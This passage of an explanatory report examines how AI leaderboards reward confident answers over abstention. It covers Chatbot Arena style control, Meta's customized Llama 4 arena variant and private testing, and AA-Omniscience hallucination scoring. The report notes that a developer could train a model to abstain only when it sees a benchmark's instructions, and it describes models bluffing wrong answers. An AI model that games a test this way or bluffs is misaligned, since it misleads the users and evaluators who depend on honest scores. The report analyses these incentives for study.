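For its first nine months, style control was also easy to ignore. The technical report *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) includes a copy of the leaderboard from 18 May 2025 that still lists the uncorrected rank first. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says the corrected ranking became the default view that month. At least one developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, had paid attention to the corrected ranking earlier. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that its reasoning model shared first place in January 2025 with style control on.

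Other organisers adopted similar corrections. The French site applies one by default, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes controls for length and formatting on a rival leaderboard. Models still differed greatly in style in 2026. When Zilinskas and colleagues switched on the French site's correction in July, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium fell from 2nd to 28th. If all developers had settled on a similar style, the correction would have moved few models. However, the ranking includes some older models, and developers may care little about a French leaderboard.

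Developers could also have turned to features that style control left out. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues remarked that recent models on Chatbot Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. When they also controlled for emoji and emotional tone, xAI's Grok-3 fell and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rose. Greater expressiveness would be a natural response to style control, but it may have other causes.

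Huang and colleagues directly observed how developers responded to votes, although the developers were AI agents. Ten agents each trained the same small model, and people compared the results on a site modelled on Chatbot Arena. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three days to improve it.

Five of the ten new models wrote longer answers. The typical answer from the model trained by DeepSeek's agent grew from 61 tokens (words or parts of words) to 508. Even with style control, that model went from 207 points behind a reference model to 35 behind, perhaps because its original answers had been too short to be useful. The typical answer from the model trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shrank from 519 tokens to 305, and the model kept its place. Feedback from voters can therefore change answer length considerably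 within days, in either direction, but companies have goals besides votes.

### Llama 4 and private testing

At least one developer built a model to win votes, whether or not any responded to style control. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that the version on the site was not the one the public could download. Meta had called the version on the site an "experimental chat version" in its announcement. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators, by then known as LMArena, said Meta should have made clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

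LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version to the site and tightened its policy. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the public version ranked 32nd on 12 April and that score differences between models were often marginal.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the release. The paper's data covered two million comparisons and 243 models. It found that a few large developers could test many variants and publish only the best score. These developers also received far more of the site's data. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with publicly available weights shared about 30%.

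To test whether such data was valuable, Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of it. Raising its share of the training data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from the site's prompts. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that any developer could test private variants, under a policy public since March 2024. It objected that the experiment used ArenaHard, where an AI model judges the answers, and so did not show what would happen with human voters. It also estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes would inflate a score by only about 11 points, and that fresh votes would remove this advantage.

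A rough calculation supports that estimate. On the leaderboard of 18 May 2025, a score based on about 5,700 votes had a margin of error of 7 or 8 points. With 3,000 votes, the typical error would be about 5 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good variants would score about 12 points too high. A model with an 11-point lead should win only 51.6% of votes. But the top scores were so close that 11 points could have lifted the fourth-placed model to second.

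This estimate covers only luck. If the variants really differ, a developer can use private testing to find the one voters like most, and fresh votes will not remove that advantage. LMArena considers such testing a benefit because it helps developers identify their best models. It benefits users only if the qualities that win votes also make a model more useful. After the dispute, LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

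### Do users prefer confident answers?

An error penalty on a benchmark may have little effect if users reward bluffing. Suppose one model answers a question with probability p of being right, while its rival says "I don't know". The voter prefers the answer unless they notice that it is wrong, which happens with probability d when there is an error. The answer then wins with probability

**1 − (1 − p)d.**

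If an answer has a 20% chance of being right and voters notice 30% of errors, it beats an abstention 76% of the time. Even if voters notice every error, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, the same threshold as with an error penalty of 1. The incentive to bluff is stronger still if voters who notice an error choose "both are bad", since the ratings treat that as a tie and a guess could then never do worse than an abstention.

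Some evidence suggests that people tolerate errors in this way. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked people and AI models to judge answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. An honest "I don't know" is very short, so it might be rated lower too.

The experiment by Huang and colleagues also suggests that votes and error penalties can favour different models. Without style control, voters preferred the Nvidia-trained reference model to all ten of the agents' models. Yet in the first round, all ten had beaten it on an Artificial Analysis test that penalises wrong answers. WildBench's results matched the votes most closely, and its grading instructions can rank a hallucination above an honest "I don't know".

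None of these studies isolates confidence, because answers of any length can be confident or doubtful. A direct test would measure whether people prefer confident or cautious wording of the same answer, using both correct and incorrect answers.

Paying customers may not prefer confident answers, even if Chatbot Arena voters do. Voters choose soon after reading an answer and lose nothing if it later proves false. A company that uses a model to check contracts or answer customers' questions may discover a mistake and have to pay for it, so it has a reason to want fewer errors. A benchmark with an error penalty would help such companies find suitable models. OpenAI's release of the cautious GPT-5-mini is consistent with demand for fewer errors. With open rubrics, a developer could also try to please both voters and customers by making a model cautious only when the prompt states a penalty.

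Chatbot Arena could try to correct for confidence as it does for length. But a correction based only on wording would remove credit for justified confidence as well as for bluffing. Telling them apart would require information about which answers were right, which votes alone do not provide.

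## An AI index that began to penalise wrong answers

In November 2025, two months after Kalai and colleagues released their preprint, the company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that deducts a point for each wrong answer. In January 2026 it added the benchmark to its Intelligence Index, which ranks AI models by their combined score on several tests. News outlets often quote the index when a developer releases a model. Adding the benchmark to the index is the closest thing so far to a real-world test of the proposal to penalise errors on a leading leaderboard.

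### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

In its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis objected to grading without a penalty for wrong answers, for the same reason as Kalai and colleagues. Unlike them, it wanted a penalty only on tests of factual knowledge, because a failed attempt can still be useful in work such as coding.

The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write questions from authoritative sources and remove ambiguous ones. They also tested the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. An AI grader marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, when a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly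 correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

Models answer without a search engine or other tools. The instructions ask them to say so when they don't know the answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The instructions don't include the size of the penalty, so the test falls between one with an open rubric and one with a hidden penalty.

Artificial Analysis reports accuracy and two other measures:

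**net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions**

**hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly**

Both formulas treat partly correct answers the same as abstentions. The net score is equivalent to an error penalty of 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one.

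At launch, only three of the 36 models in the paper had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although it got only 36% of the questions right, compared with 39% for both GPT-5 and Grok 4. When it did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 48% of the time (its hallucination rate), compared with 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4. The smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but got only 16% of the questions right.

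A model that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged this limitation but considered it unlikely to matter in practice, since even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. They suggested that a later version could deduct half a point per error instead of a full point.

### How much caution is worth in the index

AA-Omniscience was one of ten benchmarks in version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index. The same update removed MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU that does not penalise errors. Artificial Analysis has since raised the new benchmark's weight. From June 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience made up 8% of the index and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) made up 4%. In September the weights rose to 10% and 5%, and version 5.0 kept them in October. The net score is not part of the index.

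At a weight of 5%, a model gains one index point for each 20-point cut in its hallucination rate if its accuracy stays the same. One point can be enough to change the order of the top models. When version 5.0 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, GPT-6 Astra second with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol third with 55.

Most of the index gives a model no reason to abstain. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, makes up 10% of the index, and half of its 1,000 questions test knowledge. Models must state their confidence in each answer, but only right answers count towards the score, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. AutomationBench-AA, which tests whether AI agents can complete office tasks, does penalise one kind of mistake. An agent that breaks something it should have left alone gets zero for the task, even if it did everything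 else right. But an agent that does nothing also gets zero, so a risky attempt never scores less than no attempt.

A model could therefore lead the index while hallucinating heavily. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took first place in April 2026 with a hallucination rate of 86%. Cutting that rate to 50% would have added only 1.4 points at the weight that Artificial Analysis adopted in June.

AA-Omniscience made more difference to the score of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Astra scored six points higher on the index than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and about two-fifths of that gain came from AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate was 41 percentage points lower, which added about two points to its index score, and its accuracy was four percentage points higher, which added 0.4.

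Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the Google model's gains on the index to fewer hallucinations and better performance as an agent. Argon scored 53, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but based on the index's weights, AA-Omniscience contributed only about 1.25 points of the 23-point gain. Lower accuracy offset part of the reward for fewer hallucinations.

### Hallucination rates from one model to the next

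The table shows results for leading models on the original 6,000 questions. The last column gives the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly, which can be calculated from the two columns before it.

| Developer | Model | Release | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
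| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | 59% | 92% | 38% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 56% | 88% | 39% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 54% | 91% | 42% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 55% | 50% | 23% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | August 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
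| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 65% | 64% | 22% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% |

Google's hallucination rate fell the most. Gemini 3 Pro came out within days of the benchmark and took first place with a net score of 13, mainly because of its high accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Three months later, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower. Its accuracy was almost the same. Argon was more cautious still, giving 15 fewer wrong answers and five fewer right answers per hundred questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

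OpenAI's rate rose for most of the year and then nearly halved. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that, unlike some models, it had improved without losing accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol, released later that month, had a similar rate of 54%.

The hallucination rate of xAI's models fell at first. In spring 2026, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate of any model that Artificial Analysis listed, at 17%. The rate then rose to 25% with Grok 4.3 and 54% with Grok 4.5.

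Anthropic's models also began to answer more often when they were unsure. The Decoder reported that this rate rose by 14 percentage points, to 50%, between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it gave more right answers than Fable 5, but also more wrong answers, by about the same number. Its net score therefore did not change.

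The hallucination rate makes the recent Claude models look worse than they are. Fable 5.1 has a far higher rate than Claude 4.1 Opus, yet it gave fewer wrong answers, 24 per hundred questions against 31. It answered many more questions correctly, so its rate is calculated from a much smaller group of questions.

### New questions and a new grader

Version 1.1 of the benchmark, which Artificial Analysis introduced with version 5.0 of the index, has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published for developers to use. It also corrected or clarified others and added new ones. Scores from the two versions of the benchmark are not comparable.

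Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% on the original questions and 4% on the new ones. Flawed questions may explain part of the difference, because a model loses a point for a correct answer when the official answer is wrong. Comparing Gemini 3 Pro's 88% with Argon's 4% therefore overstates Google's improvement. On the original questions, the rate fell from 88% to 15%.

Gemini 4 Carbon, a related Google model, also has a hallucination rate of about 4% on version 1.1. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that this is the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly.

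Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, leads version 1.1 with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. These figures imply a hallucination rate of about 57%. Fable 5.1 had a net score of 43 on the original questions. The new questions are unlikely to explain this 24-point rise, because most models score lower on them.

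Artificial Analysis also changed the AI model that grades the answers in August 2026. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), this changed most models' overall index scores by less than a point, but could affect scores on a single benchmark more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a net score of 40 for Claude Fable 5 at its release in June, and the score was about 43 by September. For Claude Opus 5, Artificial Analysis later listed an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37, which imply a hallucination rate of about 62% rather than 50%. The new grader or a different setting of the model could explain the difference.

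Small changes between models tested months apart therefore mean little. The falls at Google and OpenAI are too large to dismiss for that reason, and OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from the same comparison.

### Did the index cause the falls?

The best evidence that the new scoring changed what developers optimise for comes from Google. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points while accuracy hardly changed. If the model had simply learned more facts, its accuracy would have risen, so Google probably made it more likely to decline questions it could not answer correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro also appeared about a month after AA-Omniscience joined the index.

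However, a month is a short time to change a model. If Google was responding to Artificial Analysis, it was more likely responding to the benchmark's launch in November and the bad publicity that followed, which did not depend on a 5% weight in the index. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*, for example, said that the model would almost always bluff when it didn't know something.

The timing at OpenAI fits less well. Its models' hallucination rate rose after the benchmark joined the index, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 92% was the highest of any OpenAI model in the table. The rate fell with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The weight of the non-hallucination rate rose from 4% to 5% that month, too late to influence how OpenAI trained Astra, because Artificial Analysis (2026) was reporting results from the reweighted index on 4 September and had tested the model by 9 September. OpenAI may still have responded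 to the benchmark earlier in the year, after a delay.

The increases at xAI and Anthropic are evidence against a strong effect. Every developer faced the same index, so a powerful incentive should have pushed most of them in the same direction. Anthropic moved slightly against that incentive. Under the weights in force from September, Fable 5.1 earned about 0.3 points less from AA-Omniscience than Fable 5, because its higher hallucination rate outweighed its higher accuracy. Anthropic may have judged that users would value the additional right answers, or may have improved other abilities without aiming at this benchmark.

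There is no control group, because Artificial Analysis scores all the leading developers by the same rules. Several other things could have reduced hallucination during the same year. Kalai and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, were making their case publicly. Errors were also becoming more expensive for users. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000. Such cases give law firms a good reason to prefer a cautious model, whatever the index rewards.

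Some developers had also shown an interest in caution before AA-Omniscience existed. Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates when the benchmark launched, so Anthropic must have made them cautious, deliberately or by accident, without it. OpenAI had released the cautious GPT-5-mini the previous summer.

Better instruction-following could also have contributed. The benchmark instructs models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so a model that follows instructions more closely will abstain more often on the benchmark. As with open rubrics, its behaviour in ordinary conversations might change less.

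Developers could raise this score. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard", meaning that developers know how to improve a score once they have picked one. Keeping most of the questions private makes it difficult to train a model on the answers, but a developer could still train a model to abstain when it reads the benchmark's instructions, which Jackson and colleagues published in full.

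The index may have added to the pressure on Google and OpenAI, but the results are too uneven to show that it caused the falls. Direct evidence would have to come from the developers. For example, a developer might report in a system card, the document describing how it tested a model, that it used AA-Omniscience to choose between versions. Comparing the results with hallucination tests outside the index would also help. If a developer's models improved only on AA-Omniscience, the developer would probably have been optimising for that benchmark.

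### When a correct answer lowers the score

In sport, organisers can look for a faulty rule by asking whether a better result ever earns a lower reward. Version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index fails this check. The calculations that follow apply the published formula to published scores, but Artificial Analysis did not make them. AA-Omniscience contributes

**10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)**

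points to a model's index score. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score imply that it gets 79 questions in every hundred right and 12 wrong. The table treats the other nine as abstentions, although a few may be partly correct answers, and shows how various changes would affect the model's scores.

| Change | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Index points | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 12 | 9 | 10.04 | 67 |
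| One abstention becomes a right answer | 80 | 12 | 8 | 10.00 | 68 |
| All nine abstentions become right answers | 88 | 12 | 0 | 8.80 | 76 |
| One error becomes a right answer | 80 | 11 | 9 | 10.25 | 69 |
| One error becomes an abstention | 79 | 11 | 10 | 10.28 | 68 |

If the model learns the answer to a question on which it used to abstain, its contribution to the index falls from 10.04 to 10.00. It still makes 12 errors, but now out of 20 questions that it did not get right instead of 21, so its hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60%. That rise lowers the score by more than the extra right answer raises it. If the model learns the answers to all nine questions on which it abstained, it loses more than a point.

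Replacing an error with a right answer always helps, because it raises accuracy and lowers the hallucination rate, but Fable 5.2 would gain slightly more by replacing the error with an abstention. The net score avoids this problem because a right answer always raises it, and raises it more when it replaces an error than when it replaces an abstention.

The flaw affects accurate models most. Let m be the share of questions that a model does not get right and h its hallucination rate. Turning a small share of abstentions into right answers raises the accuracy part of the formula by 10 times that share and lowers the other part by 5h/m times the share. The model's score falls when 5h/m is greater than 10, or

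**h > 2m.**

For Fable 5.2, h (57%) is greater than 2m (42%), so the score falls. On the original questions, the same was true of Fable 5.1 (73% against 66%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (92% against 82%), but not of GPT-6 Astra (51% against 74%). A model that gets fewer than half the questions right cannot be affected, because 2m is then above 100%, which h cannot exceed. The problem therefore could not affect any model in the launch paper, the best of which got 39% right, but it will become more common as models improve.

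In an extreme case, a model that answered 99% of the questions correctly and 1% wrongly would earn 9.9 points, fewer than Fable 5.2 earns now. Its hallucination rate would be 100%, because all its failures would be wrong answers rather than abstentions. If it abstained on the last 1% instead, it would earn 14.9 points.

### A penalty that depends on the model

An ordinary error penalty sets the same break-even probability for every model. Under the index's formula, this probability depends on how the model is already doing. If a model abstains on, or partly answers, a share a of the questions, it should answer a few more only when its chance of being right is above

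**m / (2m² + a).**

A model that never answers has m and a both equal to 1, so it should answer any question on which it is more than one-third sure. On the original questions, the confidence threshold for answering was about 54% for Gemini 4 Argon, 81% for GPT-6 Astra and 95% for Claude Fable 5. For Fable 5.1 it was above 100%, so even an answer it was certain of would have lowered its score.

The formula can therefore reward too much caution. Suppose a developer made Fable 5.2 abstain more often, and the model withheld two right answers for every error it avoided. With 67 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 27 abstentions, its contribution to the index would rise from 10.04 to 10.79, but its net score would fall from 67 to 61. Most users would probably prefer the original model.

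In milder cases, the formula and the net score agree. If the same model avoided six errors and lost only three right answers, the index would give it 11.35 points and its net score would rise to 70. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. Kalai and colleagues want a new scoring rule to reverse this kind of decision, and the index does so.

A model that never answers also scores fairly well. Its hallucination rate is zero, and the formula gives it 5.0 points. A model that always answers and is right 40% of the time gets 4.0, and would need to be right half the time to match the silent model. The net score ranks the two in the same order, giving the silent model 0 and the other −20. A penalty of 1 is meant to rank a silent model above one that is wrong more often than right, so this is less clearly a fault.

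The hallucination table is a poor guide to which model to use. By late summer 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original questions, at 1%. It is a tiny model, with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On version 1.1, another tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, comes third with 8%, behind the two Gemini 4 models. Accuracy on this benchmark rises with size, so models this small probably know few of the answers and reach such low rates by declining to answer almost everything. Under the current formula, MiniCPM5-1B would earn at least 4.95 points for its results on the original questions, even if it got none of them right. GPT-5, with 39% right, would earn 4.85.

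In practice, such a model gains little from abstaining, because it does badly on the rest of the index. The loss for learning a new fact is also tiny. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all ones it had abstained on, it would lose 0.04 points on an index that Artificial Analysis usually reports in whole numbers. Developers are unlikely to withhold knowledge from a model to avoid that loss, but they might well adjust how often it abstains, since this can add a point or more and is much easier than teaching it new facts.

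Artificial Analysis could remove the flaw and keep the weights by replacing the hallucination rate with the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. A right answer would then always add twice as much as a wrong answer subtracts. This is equivalent to an error penalty of one half, so the break-even probability would be one-third for every model. Jackson and colleagues had already suggested that penalty as a possible change to the net score.

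## Whether models can be made to follow an error penalty

An error penalty can change AI models only if developers know how to make a model follow it. They can state the penalty in the prompt and let the model decide when to abstain, which is how open rubrics are meant to work, or they can train the model with a reward that includes the penalty. Prompting has mostly worked badly. Training can produce a model suited to one penalty, but it has been less successful at producing models that adjust to whatever penalty a question states.

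### Abstaining without weighing the stakes

In the SimpleQA experiment, four leading models mostly abstained more as the stated penalty rose, though not enough to score above zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that smaller models can abstain often without weighing the stakes, so more abstention under a penalty does not prove that a model is weighing them.

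Moon tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, for 12 versions in all. The questions were short and factual, and the prompts used the wording of Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics. Moon told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%, and an abstention earned that percentage of a right answer's score. These thresholds are equivalent to error penalties of 1, 3 and 9. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

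| Prompt | No rule stated | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although models should abstain more at a higher threshold. Without the line, the same increase in threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

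Abstention had little room to rise from 93%. But Moon also tried the extra line on four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions, and the higher threshold raised their abstention rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Moon then checked whether each model's decisions on the same question were consistent. Raising the threshold does not make an answer more likely to be right, so a model that abstains when it needs to be 50% sure should also abstain when it needs to be 90% sure. Without the extra line, the models made such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40%. A model that compared a fixed estimate of its confidence with the threshold would never do this, but the stated threshold may have changed the models' confidence, and some reversals may be noise. With the extra line, reversals were rare, but a model can pass this check by abstaining on almost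 everything.

The models might have failed because they did not know how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon gave them a proposed answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether they would give it. If that probability was 80%, they should have given the answer at a threshold of 50% and withheld it at 90%. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Some models gave their own view of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, which may partly explain the low average. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46, yet its abstention rate on ordinary questions rose by only 3.4 points.

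### Mixed results from larger models

Stating the penalty has also had little effect on much larger models. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither figure changed much as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when its answer is more than 99% likely to be correct. A model that answered every question and got 90% right would lose an average of 9.1 points per question.

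Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, which tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on Humanity's Last Exam. The models were wrong far more often on this benchmark and had more reason to abstain. Telling them to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

By contrast, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, got models to abstain more by raising a stated confidence threshold. They turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test and told each model to judge its confidence silently, then answer only if that confidence exceeded the threshold. GPT-4o adjusted to the threshold but was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

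Google's Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the same prompt, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers reworded the prompt 20 ways and used the version that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also showed that Gemma's abstention depends on something like confidence. When they strengthened or weakened the internal activity associated with confidence, the abstention rate ranged from 7% to 66.5%.

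Differences between models probably explain part of the disagreement. Moon gave four of the small models the open-rubric wording on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and none abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%. The questions and wording were close to those in the SimpleQA experiment, so the leading models seem to have been better at following the rule.

This does not explain why the leading models in the other two studies ignored penalties of up to 100. One possible reason is that the prompts in those studies stated a penalty and left the model to work out the break-even probability, whereas open rubrics and Kumaran and colleagues' prompts stated the threshold directly. None of these studies compared the two approaches on the same large models. Most of the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond better.

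### Wording matters more than the size of the penalty

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions, so that abstaining was the only way to avoid an error. For each model, they then examined the questions it had always answered correctly when the right option was there. GPT-5-mini still picked a wrong option on 13.1% of these when the penalty was half a point, 12.8% when it was one point and 13.2% when it was two.

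Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. With a penalty of one point, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 23.5% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the scoring, and 12.8% when it also told the model to abstain if none of the options was valid. For Gemini 3 Flash, the same change cut the rate from 31.2% to 9.1%. But the range of penalties was narrow. If a right answer earns four points, as in Kim and Jung's main test, raising the penalty from half a point to two points raises the break-even probability only from 11% to 33%.

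*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested much more extreme scoring on GPT-5-mini. It started with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70%.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Break-even probability | Errors among the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 41.8% |
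| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | None: always abstain | 28.5% |

Multiplying the penalty for errors by 100 did not reduce them. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 did reduce errors, but the model did not follow that rule either. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned one, the model should never have answered, yet it still answered about two-thirds of the questions it would have got right.

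This somewhat supports Kalai and colleagues' preference for describing the rule as a reward for abstaining. But Moon's prompts also described it that way, and raising the reward from 50% to 90% of the value of a right answer did not increase abstention. Moon suggests that whether the prompt rewards abstaining may matter more than the size of the reward.

Small changes in phrasing can also affect the abstention rate more than the threshold does. With the threshold fixed at 75%, two paraphrases of Moon's rule produced abstention rates of 10% and 35%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, with no threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

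### Training with a penalty for errors

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models on questions with known answers. The model tries each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the attempts that score above average more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, as on most benchmarks. Mohamadi and colleagues changed the reward to 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer.

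Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer, L, is 3 and the model gets a question right half the time. Its answers earn 0.5 − 0.5 × 3, or −1 point on average. An abstention earns 0, so training makes the model more likely to abstain. On a question it gets right 90% of the time, its answers average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.6 points, so training makes it more likely to answer. The model only needs to learn to tell the two kinds of question apart, which it can do without seeing the penalty or calculating the break-even probability.

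Training with an error penalty can teach a model to abstain only if the model sometimes abstains during training. If it answers on every attempt at a question, right answers score above the average for those attempts and wrong ones below it, whatever the penalty. Training then favours right answers over wrong ones, but the model never learns that abstaining scores better than giving an answer that is likely to be wrong.

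Mohamadi and colleagues first trained a small model on logic puzzles. With no penalty for wrong answers, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got less than 2% wrong and abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. They then trained separate copies of a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult mathematics problems. The table shows results per hundred problems, with scores calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

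| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | About 0 | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Training with a penalty of 1 avoided about five errors for each right answer lost. That trade would raise a model's score even on a benchmark with an error penalty of only 0.2. Raising the training penalty to 10 avoided another 3.5 errors but lost almost 25 more right answers. The most cautious model is therefore the better choice only if an error does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

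A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would still put the model trained without a penalty first, by one point. These results support Kalai and colleagues' argument more directly than the SimpleQA experiment did, because here the researchers changed the models. The results also suggest that developers would know how to get a high score under a mild, fixed penalty if they wanted one.

### When the model stops answering

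A high penalty can teach a model to abstain on everything, as Mohamadi and colleagues saw on the logic puzzles when they raised the penalty to 20. With a penalty of 10, the model came close to this about 80 steps into training, when it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, it abstained on 10% of the easy puzzles but still on more than 95% of the hard ones.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can get stuck abstaining on nearly every question. Suppose it starts by answering everything and is right half the time. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, it averages −1 point per question. It would score best by learning which questions to skip, but it can quickly raise its average to zero by skipping them all. Once it almost never answers, it gets little evidence that some of its answers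 would have earned points.

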